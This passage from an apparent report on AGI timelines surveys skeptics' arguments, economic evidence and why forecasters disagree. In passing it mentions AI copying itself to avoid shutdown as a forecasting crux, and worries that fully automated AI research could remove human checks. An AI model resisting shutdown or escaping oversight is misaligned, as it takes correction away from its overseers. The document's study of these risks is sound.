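| Marcus: neural networks need a separate system for handling symbols | A model with no access to code or a proof checker stays reliable on problems very unlike its training data |
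| Chollet: current systems still can't handle real novelty as people do | Models master ARC-AGI-4 within months, without special preparation |
| Sutton and Patel: a model that stops learning after training can't grow into a job | After six months of work, a model with fixed parameters and its own notes has improved as much as a new employee |

LeCun also predicted in January 2025 that within three to five years nobody in their right mind would use language models of the current type as the central part of an AI system. Nearly two years later, all the leading systems are still built around them.

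Other versions of the argument no longer yield predictions. Someone who says that a model only matches patterns, whatever it proves or builds, hasn't said what it will fail to do. That claim might matter to philosophers, but it can't support a forecast. ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, so the next result may come soon.

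## Economic evidence and slow adoption

Some skeptics accept that AI is improving quickly but doubt that the world will change quickly as a result. They would not be surprised if AI passed every test that critics of current methods have proposed. Their evidence is mostly economic. Some of it bears on when human-level AI will arrive, but most of it concerns how long AI's effects will take to spread.

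### AI as normal technology

The best-known version of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Sayash Kapoor and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect profound effects. They argue that a technology changes the economy only after several separate steps, and that speeding up one step doesn't shorten the others. Narayanan uses software as the example in his slides on the essay from a 2025 World Bank conference.

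| Step | Example | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Products | A code editor with AI built in | A model that can do a task may not do it reliably |
| Early adoption | People make simple apps for themselves | Users need time to learn what AI is good for |
| Reorganization | Software tailored to each user | Companies, laws and customs have to change |

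Factories took about forty years to get much out of electricity. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned an overhead shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to every machine. When central power stations appeared in the early 1880s, many owners replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and kept the shaft, which gained them little. The larger gain came from giving each machine its own small motor, because owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. The new layout often required a new building, and owners whose old buildings still worked had little reason to replace them. The new design spread in the 1920s, when productivity growth in American manufacturing was about five percentage points a year higher than in the decade before.

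Steam took even longer to raise productivity. The IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam had no noticeable effect until after 1830, because the industries that first used it were a small part of the economy. But the IMF also notes that computers took much less time to raise productivity than early steam did, so the delay is not fixed at forty years.

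AI also needs no new wiring, and a company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people on the day it launches. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in September 2025, in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that people who have access to AI don't necessarily use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. Most American doctors in a 2024 survey used AI, but only 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.

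The ChatGPT example also shows how quickly a barrier to adoption can disappear. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT began choosing the model automatically, and use of reasoning models rose dramatically. Having to choose a model had held users back, and once the company removed that step, they didn't need years to change their habits. Air traffic control, another of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples, has been slower to change and still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the harm from the delay is obvious.

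None of this shows when AGI will arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their argument. The argument does bear on timing in one place, where Narayanan suggests in his slides that AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades. If so, slow adoption would also slow the development of new capabilities, at least for skills that developers can't teach with automatically checked exercises.

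### When some tasks can't be automated

Suppose an insurer takes 100 days to settle a large claim: 90 days of paperwork and 10 days of waiting for an inspector to visit the damaged building. If AI makes the paperwork instantaneous, the claim takes 10 days. That is ten times faster, but even a perfect AI could not speed it up further without shortening the wait for the inspector.

In general, if AI makes a share p of a process s times faster, then

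overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If 90% of a process becomes 10 times faster, the whole process gets only 5.3 times faster. As the speed-up of that 90% grows without limit, the overall speed-up approaches 10. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, and something similar applies to an economy in which people need automated and unautomated work in fairly fixed proportions. For example, AI could help lawyers write ten times as many briefs, but courts would not resolve ten times as many cases unless judges also worked faster.

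The argument allows larger effects than it first seems to. If AI multiplied output by ten over thirty years, it would add about 8% a year to growth, far more than the world economy has ever sustained. Over ten years, it would add 26% a year. Growth would stay ordinary only if AI left a much larger share of work to people, or if companies adopted it slowly. If AI could do only half of all work, output could at most double, which would add 2.3% a year over thirty years.

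The last few tasks to be automated also matter most. Automating 90% of a process instead of 80% raises the limit on output from 5 times the original level to 10 times, but going from 90% to 99% raises it to 100 times. An economy with bottlenecks could therefore change modestly for years and then very fast, so modest effects now are weak evidence about the effects of automating the last tasks. Once HLMI exists, there are no tasks left that machines can't do, and only things like the length of a drug trial, a shortage of raw materials or a law that requires a human signature could still limit output.

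Narayanan doubts that jobs are just collections of tasks. In a note on Anthropic's figures for how much of the company's work AI does, he predicts that AI will take over the tasks people can specify clearly, leaving them the work between those tasks, which is hard to define but essential. He cites software engineering as a precedent. Many companies now have AI write nearly all their code but still need engineers. They release software moderately faster, and it isn't clear that their users are better off.

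This is good evidence that writing code was only part of the job. It is less clear that AI will remain unable to do the rest, since it now completes much longer tasks than it did a year ago, and longer tasks include more of the work that used to fall between shorter ones.

### Erdil and Besiroglu's case for decades

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu went further than Narayanan and Kapoor, using economic evidence to argue that AGI itself was decades away. They defended this view on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gives the numbers behind Erdil's 2045 median for remote work.

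Erdil starts with revenue because no benchmark measures how close AI is to replacing remote workers. Americans whose jobs can be done from home earn about $7.4 trillion a year. He scales this figure up to the world, allowing for the smaller share of such jobs elsewhere, and gets about $20 trillion a year. He then asks when the revenue of NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, would reach that level.

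How long NVIDIA would take to add $20 trillion in annual revenue depends on how its growth is extrapolated. If revenue kept growing by the same percentage, it would take seven or eight years. But since early 2023 annualized revenue had risen by a fairly constant amount, about $20 billion each quarter, and at that pace it would take 250 years. Erdil assumed a path in between, with the growth rate falling by about 30% each time revenue doubles. Internet companies slowed down even more sharply. Their combined revenue roughly doubled every year in the 1990s, reaching $800 billion in 2000, and has since grown about a tenth as fast.

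The annualized revenue of the leading AI companies rose from about $30 billion at the end of 2025 to at least $100 billion by July 2026, doubling about every four months. From $100 billion, it would take 7.6 more doublings to reach $20 trillion.

| Assumption after July 2026 | Revenue reaches $20 trillion | Revenue reaches $2 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps doubling every four months | Early 2029 | Early 2028 |
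| Growth rate falls by 30% with each doubling | End of 2037 | Mid-2029 |
| Doubles once a year | Early 2034 | Late 2030 |

Erdil's slowdown now gives a date close to his latest median of 2040, though he may not have reached it this way. The last column shows how much the date depends on the $20 trillion figure, which assumes that customers pay as much for AI as they paid for people. If AI did the same work for a tenth of the price, its makers would earn $2 trillion, and the date under Erdil's slowdown would move more than eight years earlier. Revenue measures how useful AI is, but it can't show by itself how much work is left to automate.

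Erdil also doubts that AI will be much more efficient than people at the hardest parts of office work. He estimates that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about a thousand times faster at translation, but less than ten times faster at researching a question on the web. So he expects that AI will need about as much computation as human brains use before it can replace people. If a brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second, all the chips NVIDIA had sold to data centers by the end of 2024 had the computing power of about 4 million brains. If chip prices keep falling at their recent rate, then in twenty years $10 trillion a year would buy about ten times the computing power of every human brain on Earth.

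This is another biological anchor, so the usual doubts about comparing AI with brains apply. Comparing AI with every brain also sets a high threshold, because most people don't work remotely.

Erdil's third reason is that AI research needs not only researchers but also data and computers for experiments. He therefore gave only about a 10% chance that progress in AI algorithms would become ten times faster in the next decade without much more computing power. He also expects the economy to lag behind after AI can do the work. The *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives 2055 to 2060 as his median date for US economic growth above 5%, ten to fifteen years after his date for AI doing remote work.

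### What interest rates imply

If investors expected AI to transform the world soon, long-term interest rates should be high. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, three economists, made this argument in a post that they later developed into a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. In both cases they want to lend less and borrow more, which pushes rates up. The usual formula is

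r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), and g is the expected growth rate. ρ measures how heavily people discount the future, including their chance of not living to see it, and σ measures how much they want to keep their spending steady over time. With ρ = 1% and σ = 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%. If everyone were certain of 30% growth, the rate would be 31%. A 5% chance of extinction each year would raise ρ, and therefore the real rate, by about five percentage points.

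At the end of 2022, the US government could borrow for 30 years at a real rate of 1.6%. Chow and colleagues modeled how much different timelines for transformative AI would raise that rate, assuming the AI has a 15% chance of killing everyone and otherwise raises economic growth to 30% a year.

| Chance of transformative AI | Increase in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
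| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

The real rates in their historical data never went above 5%, so Chow and colleagues concluded that markets were "decisively rejecting" timelines of less than ten years. That conclusion describes what investors believed a month after ChatGPT's release. Repeating the test for a later date takes only that day's yield on 30-year inflation-linked bonds. A yield of 8% would suggest that investors took short timelines seriously, but a rise of one percentage point would be very weak evidence. The 30-year rate rose by two points during 2022 alone, which Chow and colleagues attributed mainly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and central banks. That rise is nearly twice the effect of a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043. The method can detect a widespread belief that AGI is near, but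 it can't distinguish a 5% chance in investors' minds from a 20% chance.

Investors may also be wrong. Chow and colleagues reply that anyone who thinks so could bet against government bonds, and that at least $1 trillion would be at stake if rates rose by three percentage points. They also give examples of share prices reflecting secret information. In 1954, after the first hydrogen bomb tests, shares in lithium producers rose 461%, though the government had not revealed that the bombs contained lithium. But some people already knew about the lithium, whereas nobody knows when AGI will arrive. The bet is also unattractive because it can lose money for years before it pays off, and an investor who is right may end up dead or so rich that the winnings hardly matter.

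Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises a different objection, that economic growth can take different forms. If growth means more of what people already buy, an extra dollar will be worth less to them later. But if growth brings something new and expensive, such as a treatment that adds thirty healthy years, people might save more now to afford it. Interest rates could then stay low even if investors expected transformative AI.

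Low rates are therefore reasonable evidence that investors in 2022 did not expect transformative AI soon. How much weight others should give that view depends on how much investors knew about AI, and even specialists have mostly underestimated AI progress since then.

### Productivity, jobs and revenue

The economist Robert Solow complained in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere "but in the productivity statistics", and skeptics now say the same about AI. In his 2025 talk, Narayanan reported that about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. The estimated gain in labor productivity was 0.125% to 0.875%. Dividing the gain by the share of hours shows that the estimate assumes people get about 25% more done in an hour when they use AI.

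If people used AI at that level for all their work, productivity would rise by 25%. Spread over ten years, that would add about 2.3% a year, roughly doubling the normal pace in rich countries, and then the extra growth would stop. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares this kind of gain to the light bulb, which raised productivity once, as people adopted it. It contrasts this with the dynamo and the microscope, which had longer-lasting effects because they led to further inventions. The IMF thinks AI is probably like both of these.

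The averages combine very different results for different workers. Economists who studied customer-support agents found that AI suggestions helped the least skilled most, while the best agents gained little speed and got slightly lower ratings from customers. Companies also spend time training staff and reorganizing before they see any benefit, so a useful technology can look unproductive at first.

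| Evidence | What it showed | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Use at work | 0.5–3.5% of US working hours, by 2025 | How fast effects spread |
| Productivity | An estimated gain of less than 1%, by 2025 | How fast effects spread |
| Employment | Hospitals still hire radiologists, and software companies still need engineers | Mostly how fast effects spread |
| GDP | OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue equals about 0.3% of US output | How fast effects spread |
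| Revenue growth | More than tripled in the first seven months of 2026 | Both |
| Interest rates | 1.6% on 30-year US bonds at the end of 2022 | When investors expected transformative AI |

The tools in the first two rows were much weaker than those of late 2026, so their results are weak evidence of what AI could do for productivity now. Even current employment figures are hard to interpret. Narayanan notes that the demand for radiologists doesn't seem to come from any particular skill at which they beat AI. If so, employment in a profession can hold up even after AI can match its members' skills, and steady employment is poor evidence that AGI is far away.

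Revenue is better evidence of capability, because customers stop paying for things that don't work. It also affects when AGI arrives, since AI companies use it to buy computing power. But a normal technology's revenue can also grow fast from a small base. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. At that price, a 5% annual return would require $70 billion in annual profit, which is 0.35% of the wages in Erdil's calculation. Investors could therefore pay that price without expecting AI to replace most office workers.

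### Whether AI could remove the bottlenecks itself

Unlike electric motors, AI might be able to redesign the workplaces that use it. An AI that could do research and run companies could look for ways around whatever was slowing its adoption. It could start new firms instead of reorganizing old ones, much as owners of new factories could install electric motors without first removing an overhead shaft. *AI is not normal technology* argues that gradual early effects don't imply that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies.

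AGI could also arrive before the rest of the economy adopts AI. A hospital may take twenty years to reorganize around AI, but speeding up AI research only requires a few AI companies to reorganize, and they are the most eager adopters. METR's estimate that AI caused most of the recent speedup at Anthropic is evidence that this has started. Salvaggio is wary of the redacted report, citing METR's close ties to the industry and Anthropic's upcoming share sale.

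In their September 2025 newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor said that AI improving itself would not lead to superintelligence, because the main obstacles lie outside the technology. Even with a better model, people would still have to wait for clinical trials and for legislatures to change the law. They admitted that they were more likely to be wrong if AI learned to improve itself. This exception was more prominent by July 2026, when Narayanan wrote in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as self-improving AI. He still thinks that no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work.

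Others expect AI self-improvement to be real but limited. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (March 2026) predicted a year or more of rapid progress, helped by AI that writes code, but without the runaway acceleration some forecasters expect. Narayanan says that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. He thinks AI could make this worse, because researchers who all use the same few models may end up with the same ideas.

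The skeptics' answer is strongest for obstacles that people could choose to keep. A better AI might design a shorter drug trial, but a regulator would still have to accept it. Their answer is weaker for AI research, where companies need few permits and can often test results within days. AI could therefore reach human level at almost everything while hospitals and courts still worked much as they do now.

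Narayanan wants some bottlenecks to remain. He thinks people can stay in control of AI as long as they check its work at enough points, and that fully automated AI research could remove those checks. He suggests that governments regulate such research directly instead of limiting computing power.

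## Where forecasters' disagreements come from

Kokotajlo and Erdil have each spent hundreds of hours studying when AI will be able to do people's jobs, using much of the same evidence, but in 2023 their median dates for the automation of remote work were 36 years apart. A gap that wide rarely comes from a single disagreement, because a forecaster has to answer several questions to arrive at a date, and each calls for different evidence.

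| Question | Example of a disagreement | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| What is the forecast about? | Every desk job, or every job including plumbing | Agreeing on a definition |
| How likely did it look before the details? | 20% by 2100, or under 1% | Comparisons with past technologies, but only roughly |
| How much ability does it take? | Finishing month-long tasks, or learning a job as people do | Giving AI real jobs for months and seeing what goes wrong |
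| How fast is ability growing? | Time horizons double every four months, or every seven | New measurements, usually within months |
| What could interrupt the growth? | Shortages of money, chips or electricity | Company accounts and construction records, within a year or two |
| Whose judgment should count? | AI researchers, superforecasters or company staff | Their records on questions with known answers |

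The answers also interact. Suppose one forecaster thinks human-level AI needs four more orders of magnitude of effective compute than is available at the start of 2027, and expects effective compute to grow tenfold a year. Her date is 2031. Another thinks it needs eight and expects growth of 2.3-fold a year, so his date is 2049. Adopting only her requirement would move his date to 2038, and adopting only her growth rate would move it to 2035. Either change would close most of the 18-year gap. But adopting only his requirement would delay her date by just four years, and adopting only his growth rate would delay it by seven.

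### One event, two dates

The best evidence of how much wording matters comes from Katja Grace's surveys. In October 2023, her team emailed about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 answered, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Some forecast when machines will be able to do every task, called high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and others forecast when machines will be able to do every occupation, called full automation of labor (FAOL). The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116.

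Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could seemingly do every occupation. The forecast dates for the two milestones should therefore be close together, but they are 69 years apart. Each group of forecasters was asked about only one milestone, so nobody contradicted themselves. Perhaps people who read "task" think of something like a test question, while people who read "occupation" picture a surgeon's whole working life.

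Even specialists can misread the survey's definition of FAOL, which is based on what machines "could be built" to do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, explains the later date for FAOL by saying that it requires economic deployment as well as capability. If some respondents made the same mistake, that would account for part of the gap.

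Both dates were much earlier than in the previous survey, which AI Impacts had run fourteen months before, ahead of ChatGPT's release. The date for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047 and the date for FAOL from 2164 to 2116. These shifts of 13 and 48 years each cut the expected wait by a little over a third. The wording of the question greatly affected the dates but barely affected the proportional change, so these surveys are better evidence of how opinion is changing than of the year human-level AI will arrive.

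Grace ran the survey again in 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Those answers came before nearly all the developments that have since shortened forecasts, so they can't show what researchers think now.

### What the statistics add

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reexamined the individual answers from 2023 and found that forecasts also depend on whether people estimate a year or a probability. Half of the respondents were given probabilities and had to supply the years, and the other half did the reverse.

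| What researchers estimated | Median answer for HLMI | Median answer for FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

Researchers who gave a year put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 20 years away, while those who gave a probability put it 40 years away. For full automation of labor (FAOL), one group put a 10% chance 40 years away and the other put it 50 years away.

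The survey team then turned thousands of answers into one forecast by fitting a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaging the curves. Adamczewski tried using the median probability for each year instead of the average, and combined the HLMI and FAOL answers.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, average | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
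| FAOL, average | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His 50% date for FAOL differs slightly from the published 2116.)

The year 2843 comes from averaging the answers. If seven researchers out of ten are certain that FAOL will arrive by 2100 and three are certain that it never will, the average probability stays at 70% and never reaches 80%, while the median is 100% from 2100 on. The real answers were split somewhat like this, with one large group near 0% for the end of this century and another near 100%.

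Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is the better method, and chose it partly for convenience. He is much more confident that reports of the survey should show how far apart the respondents were. A quarter of them gave automation less than a 1% chance by 2048, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. He also found that the HLMI date had received far more coverage than the FAOL date. People who read that "AI researchers expect human-level AI in 2047" therefore saw the earlier of two dates, with no sign of how widely the researchers disagreed.

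### Four years, thirteen years or forty

In *AI Timelines*, a written conversation from 2023, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil avoided the problem of wording by all forecasting when AI would be able to replace 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, gave a median of 4 years. Cotra gave 13 and Erdil 40.

Kokotajlo and Cotra were closer than their medians suggest. She gave the event about a 25% chance of happening within three or four years, and he gave it about 50%. By Bayes' rule, she would move from 25% to 50% after seeing evidence only three times as likely in a world where the event happens that soon as in one where it doesn't. She said a difference this small is hard to argue about, because either side could easily find that much evidence.

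Erdil differed from them about how far to trust a model. He gave a 50% chance that a model like Tom Davidson's, which forecasts AI from growth in effective compute, captured most of what mattered. If it did, he would roughly agree with Cotra. If it didn't, he saw no other clear path to AGI. If Cotra's view implies a 90% chance of AGI within 40 years, then an overall chance of 50% means Erdil gave AGI only about a 10% chance in the case where the model is wrong. Davidson's simple formula for long research projects, which ignores everything AI has achieved, also gives about 10% for the 40 years after 2023, assuming a 1 in 300 chance of success in the first year. So Erdil's long median came largely from the possibility that progress so far was a poor guide to how much was left.

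#### Their cruxes, three years later

Both Erdil and Cotra doubted that AI would soon learn unfamiliar things as quickly as people do. Cotra pointed out that human brains evolved for hunting on the savannah and can still run companies. As a test case, she and Erdil discussed an AI trained on other kinds of video games becoming decent at its first shooting game within about an hour of play. Erdil said that if he saw this in 2025, he would probably move substantially toward Cotra's view. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra learned ARC Prize's unfamiliar games in fewer actions than the median person on nearly every level. This is close to the test case, though it came a year later than Erdil specified and the games were simpler. It is also unclear how closely Astra's training resembled those games, and Cotra had said that someone with Erdil's views should care about that. Patel, whose main doubt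 was also about learning, now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to Mowshowitz.

Cotra thought AI could transform research without this ability. She compared such a system to a grizzly bear, which evolution has made superb at catching salmon. An AI trained for programming and AI research might speed up both while remaining worse than people at learning anything else. Kokotajlo thought an AI engineer would make his team at OpenAI about ten times faster, but Cotra expected a long period of adjustment first. So far Kokotajlo looks closer on how soon the effect would start, but Cotra looks closer on its size, since METR estimates that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that some staff at leading companies now delegate all their coding to AI, but that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that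 experienced researchers can complete.

They also disagreed about whether transformative AI would arrive while companies could still scale up quickly just by spending more. Once training runs cost tens of billions of dollars, companies would have to wait for new chip factories and power plants. Kokotajlo thought transformative AI would more likely than not come before that point, and Cotra thought it would more likely come afterward. The question is still open. Spending is still rising fast, but Anthropic's computing bill of nearly $10 billion in a single quarter suggests that the period of relatively cheap growth is ending.

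Erdil and Kokotajlo also disagreed about how much to allow for unexpected delays. Erdil would multiply a forecast by some factor, while Kokotajlo would add about three years. The choice hardly matters for a four-year forecast, which becomes eight years if doubled and seven if three years are added, but a 13-year forecast becomes 26 or 16. Kokotajlo argued that people underestimate delays when they imagine a series of steps, but not when they extend a measured trend, because nobody halves the slope of Moore's law to allow for delays. His later scenario provides a partial test. He and Lifland found that events were moving more slowly than it predicted, which looks more like a multiplied delay than an added one. But many forecasts based on trends have predicted progress that was too slow, and a general rule of lengthening forecasts would have made these less accurate.

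Finally, Erdil expected AI to keep strange gaps in its abilities. His example was that GPT-4 reportedly couldn't play tic-tac-toe. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested a related idea with more than 6,000 text-based work tasks and over 60,000 ratings by experienced workers. It found that AI was improving broadly, not in sudden jumps on a few kinds of task. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, success rose from roughly 60% in mid-2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, success rates will reach 88–97% on most of these tasks by 2030. That counts against large lasting gaps, but only in written work, and the standard was "minimally sufficient" quality, which might not satisfy an employer even at a 90% success rate.

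#### How they expected to change their minds

Kokotajlo also wrote a short scenario in which AGI arrives by the end of 2026, and each forecaster estimated how likely AGI by 2027 would seem after each step. He later said the scenario was a thought experiment, not his median forecast.

| What has happened so far | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (2023) | 50% | 20% | 6% |
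| A better model than GPT-4 (early 2024) | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| A popular agent that works in the background (late 2024) | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| It plays some games decently on the first try (early 2025) | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| Millions treat it like a coworker, and AI researchers say it doubles their productivity (late 2025) | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| It does basically all of the AI research at its company (early 2026) | 95% | 87% | 95% |
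| Superintelligence (late 2026) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

By December 2026 the world looked roughly like the row for late 2025, about a year behind schedule. The percentages in that row no longer apply directly, because less time is left before 2027 ends, but they still show where each person expected the decisive evidence. Cotra's doubts were spread evenly over the steps, while Erdil's were concentrated in the step from an AI that doubles productivity to an AI that does all the work. That concentration depended on how he read the last step before superintelligence, which he had taken to mean an AI that could do nearly everything involved in running the company. If the AI could do only the research, he said, he would give a much lower number and might barely change his mind.

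Events have moved much faster than Erdil's median scenario. He thought AI might win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in five years, and it took less than two. He expected individual AI companies to have about $30 billion in annual revenue after ten years. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined annual revenue rate of $100 billion, so at least one of them had passed his figure in under three years. In 2025 he cut his median from 40 years to 30, citing revenue in particular. He didn't cut it further because he thought AI's progress in staying coherent over long tasks was still about on trend.

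Cotra said in the same discussion that her timelines had become substantially shorter, mainly because AI's performance on tasks lasting a few hours had improved almost twice as fast as she expected. But she had also expected an assistant that could book her flights by then, and AI was still of little use to her. Kokotajlo kept his median at 2027 at that point, then moved it later, and has since reversed most of that change. The November forecast by his group, Lifland and colleagues, implies a median of around the start of 2028. Erdil is now at 2040, so the 36-year gap between him and Kokotajlo has shrunk to about 12. Nearly all of the change came from Erdil moving his forecast earlier, though the two are no longer forecasting exactly the same thing.

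### Paying people to persuade each other

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to resolve such disagreements. In its 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts worked together from June to October and earned rewards for arguments that others found persuasive. The two groups often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years but disagreed sharply about whether it would cause human extinction, and neither persuaded the other much.

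Some readers suspected that the participants hadn't had time to understand each other. To test this, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran a follow-up in the spring of 2023, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters. For eight weeks the participants read, argued and joined video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on it and the median worried participant spent 31.

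| Median forecast | Skeptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant intellectual fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| AI causes extinction or other severe harm within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

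Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main cause of their disagreement. The worried participants' estimates changed only a little, and partly because of events outside the discussion. Three of the six who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying more attention to the danger after GPT-4.

The third row matters most for forecasts of human-level AI. The skeptics were about as confident as the worried group that AI would surpass people at nearly all intellectual work this century. The two groups disagreed about what would happen next, including whether AI would develop dangerous goals and whether society would respond in time. Superforecasters' low estimates of catastrophe are therefore poor evidence against AGI this century, because the same forecasters gave it a 90% chance.

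The participants also looked for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Even so, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI's abilities were weak cruxes. The skeptics said that demonstrations would move them more than theory. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was a demonstration of a kind, but it did not show the abilities specified in the question.

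These numbers reflected different ideas about what is normal. Skeptics tended to start from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants started from the extinctions of large mammals that followed the arrival of humans. Evidence about chips would not settle which starting point is better. Another strong predictor of whether people would change their minds was whether their peers did. The researchers think this is mostly reasonable, since a trusted colleague's change of mind suggests new information, but it also means that a group can keep its view because each member is waiting for the others to change theirs.

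The study shows that time and good faith may not be enough to resolve a disagreement. It had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed strongly, so we can't infer from it how stubborn forecasters are in general.

### A panel that answers every month

The institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys computer scientists, economists and other specialists every month and compares their answers with the public's (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports that the median date for AGI was 2050 in the panel's eighth round, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The panel defines AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person.

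That is in most respects an easier standard than HLMI, which includes physical work and has to cost less than human workers. Yet the panel's date is three years later than the one AI researchers gave for HLMI in 2023, so who answers a question can evidently matter as much as its wording. The panel answered before AI solved its most famous mathematical problems and before METR's report on Anthropic, so its next estimates will show how much weight these specialists give to such events. Lee contrasts LEAP with the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, which predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, so nobody will be able to score the prediction fairly.

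Experts on the panel disagree with one another too. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the most optimistic quarter gave an 81% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while the least optimistic quarter gave 30%. AI did so in 2026, which favors the optimists on this question.

LEAP's organizers once misreported a result. They described a scenario of rapid AI progress and had panelists predict what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that it best matched reality. The average answer was 23%. The first version of their report called this a 23% chance of rapid progress, and Wladawsky-Berger repeated it. But a panelist who was sure that progress would be moderate, and expected 23% of colleagues to call it rapid anyway, would have given the same answer. The organizers corrected the wording after readers objected, according to a comment on *Introducing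 LEAP*.

### A subject without a profession

People who disagree about the climate can turn to climate scientists, but Karnofsky pointed out in *AI Timelines* (an essay with the same title as the later three-way conversation) that nobody has an equivalent job for forecasting AI. That work draws on computer science, neuroscience, economics, history and probability. He thought that relying only on AI researchers would be like relying on solar or oil companies to forecast climate change, because they know some of what's needed, but predicting a technology takes different skills from building it.

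Karnofsky sympathized with readers who wanted to wait until hundreds of experts had criticized one another and reached a consensus, and he agreed that the existing discussion was small and insular. His main reply was that the technology might arrive before there were that many experts on it. He also argued that ideas attract serious critics only once enough people take them seriously, so ignoring every idea that lacks a consensus makes a consensus less likely.

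He was right about the critics. People have since examined Cotra's report in detail and found a large error, although correcting it made human-level AI look closer. Something like a profession has also begun to form around groups such as METR, Epoch AI and the AI Futures Project. It is still small. One funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, employed both Karnofsky and Cotra and paid for the study of skeptics and worried participants.

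One way to choose among forecasters is to compare their track records. Todd found that over 18 months superforecasters underestimated AI the most, experts did better, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, even though they had the strongest motive to exaggerate. However, Cotra noted in 2025 that some company employees had predicted AGI between 2020 and 2025. She said she now deferred mostly to engineers at research groups such as METR, who used the newest systems every day and also knew the theoretical arguments.

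Conditional forecasts also make expertise testable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI might soon make six years of progress in two. AI forecasting experts put it at 20% and superforecasters at 8%. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18% on the assumption that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. This is more useful than the 8% alone because it identifies a development to watch for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports movement in that direction. When people compared AI's decisions about what to do next in a research project with those of human researchers, an Anthropic model won 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

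### Ord's case for a wide range

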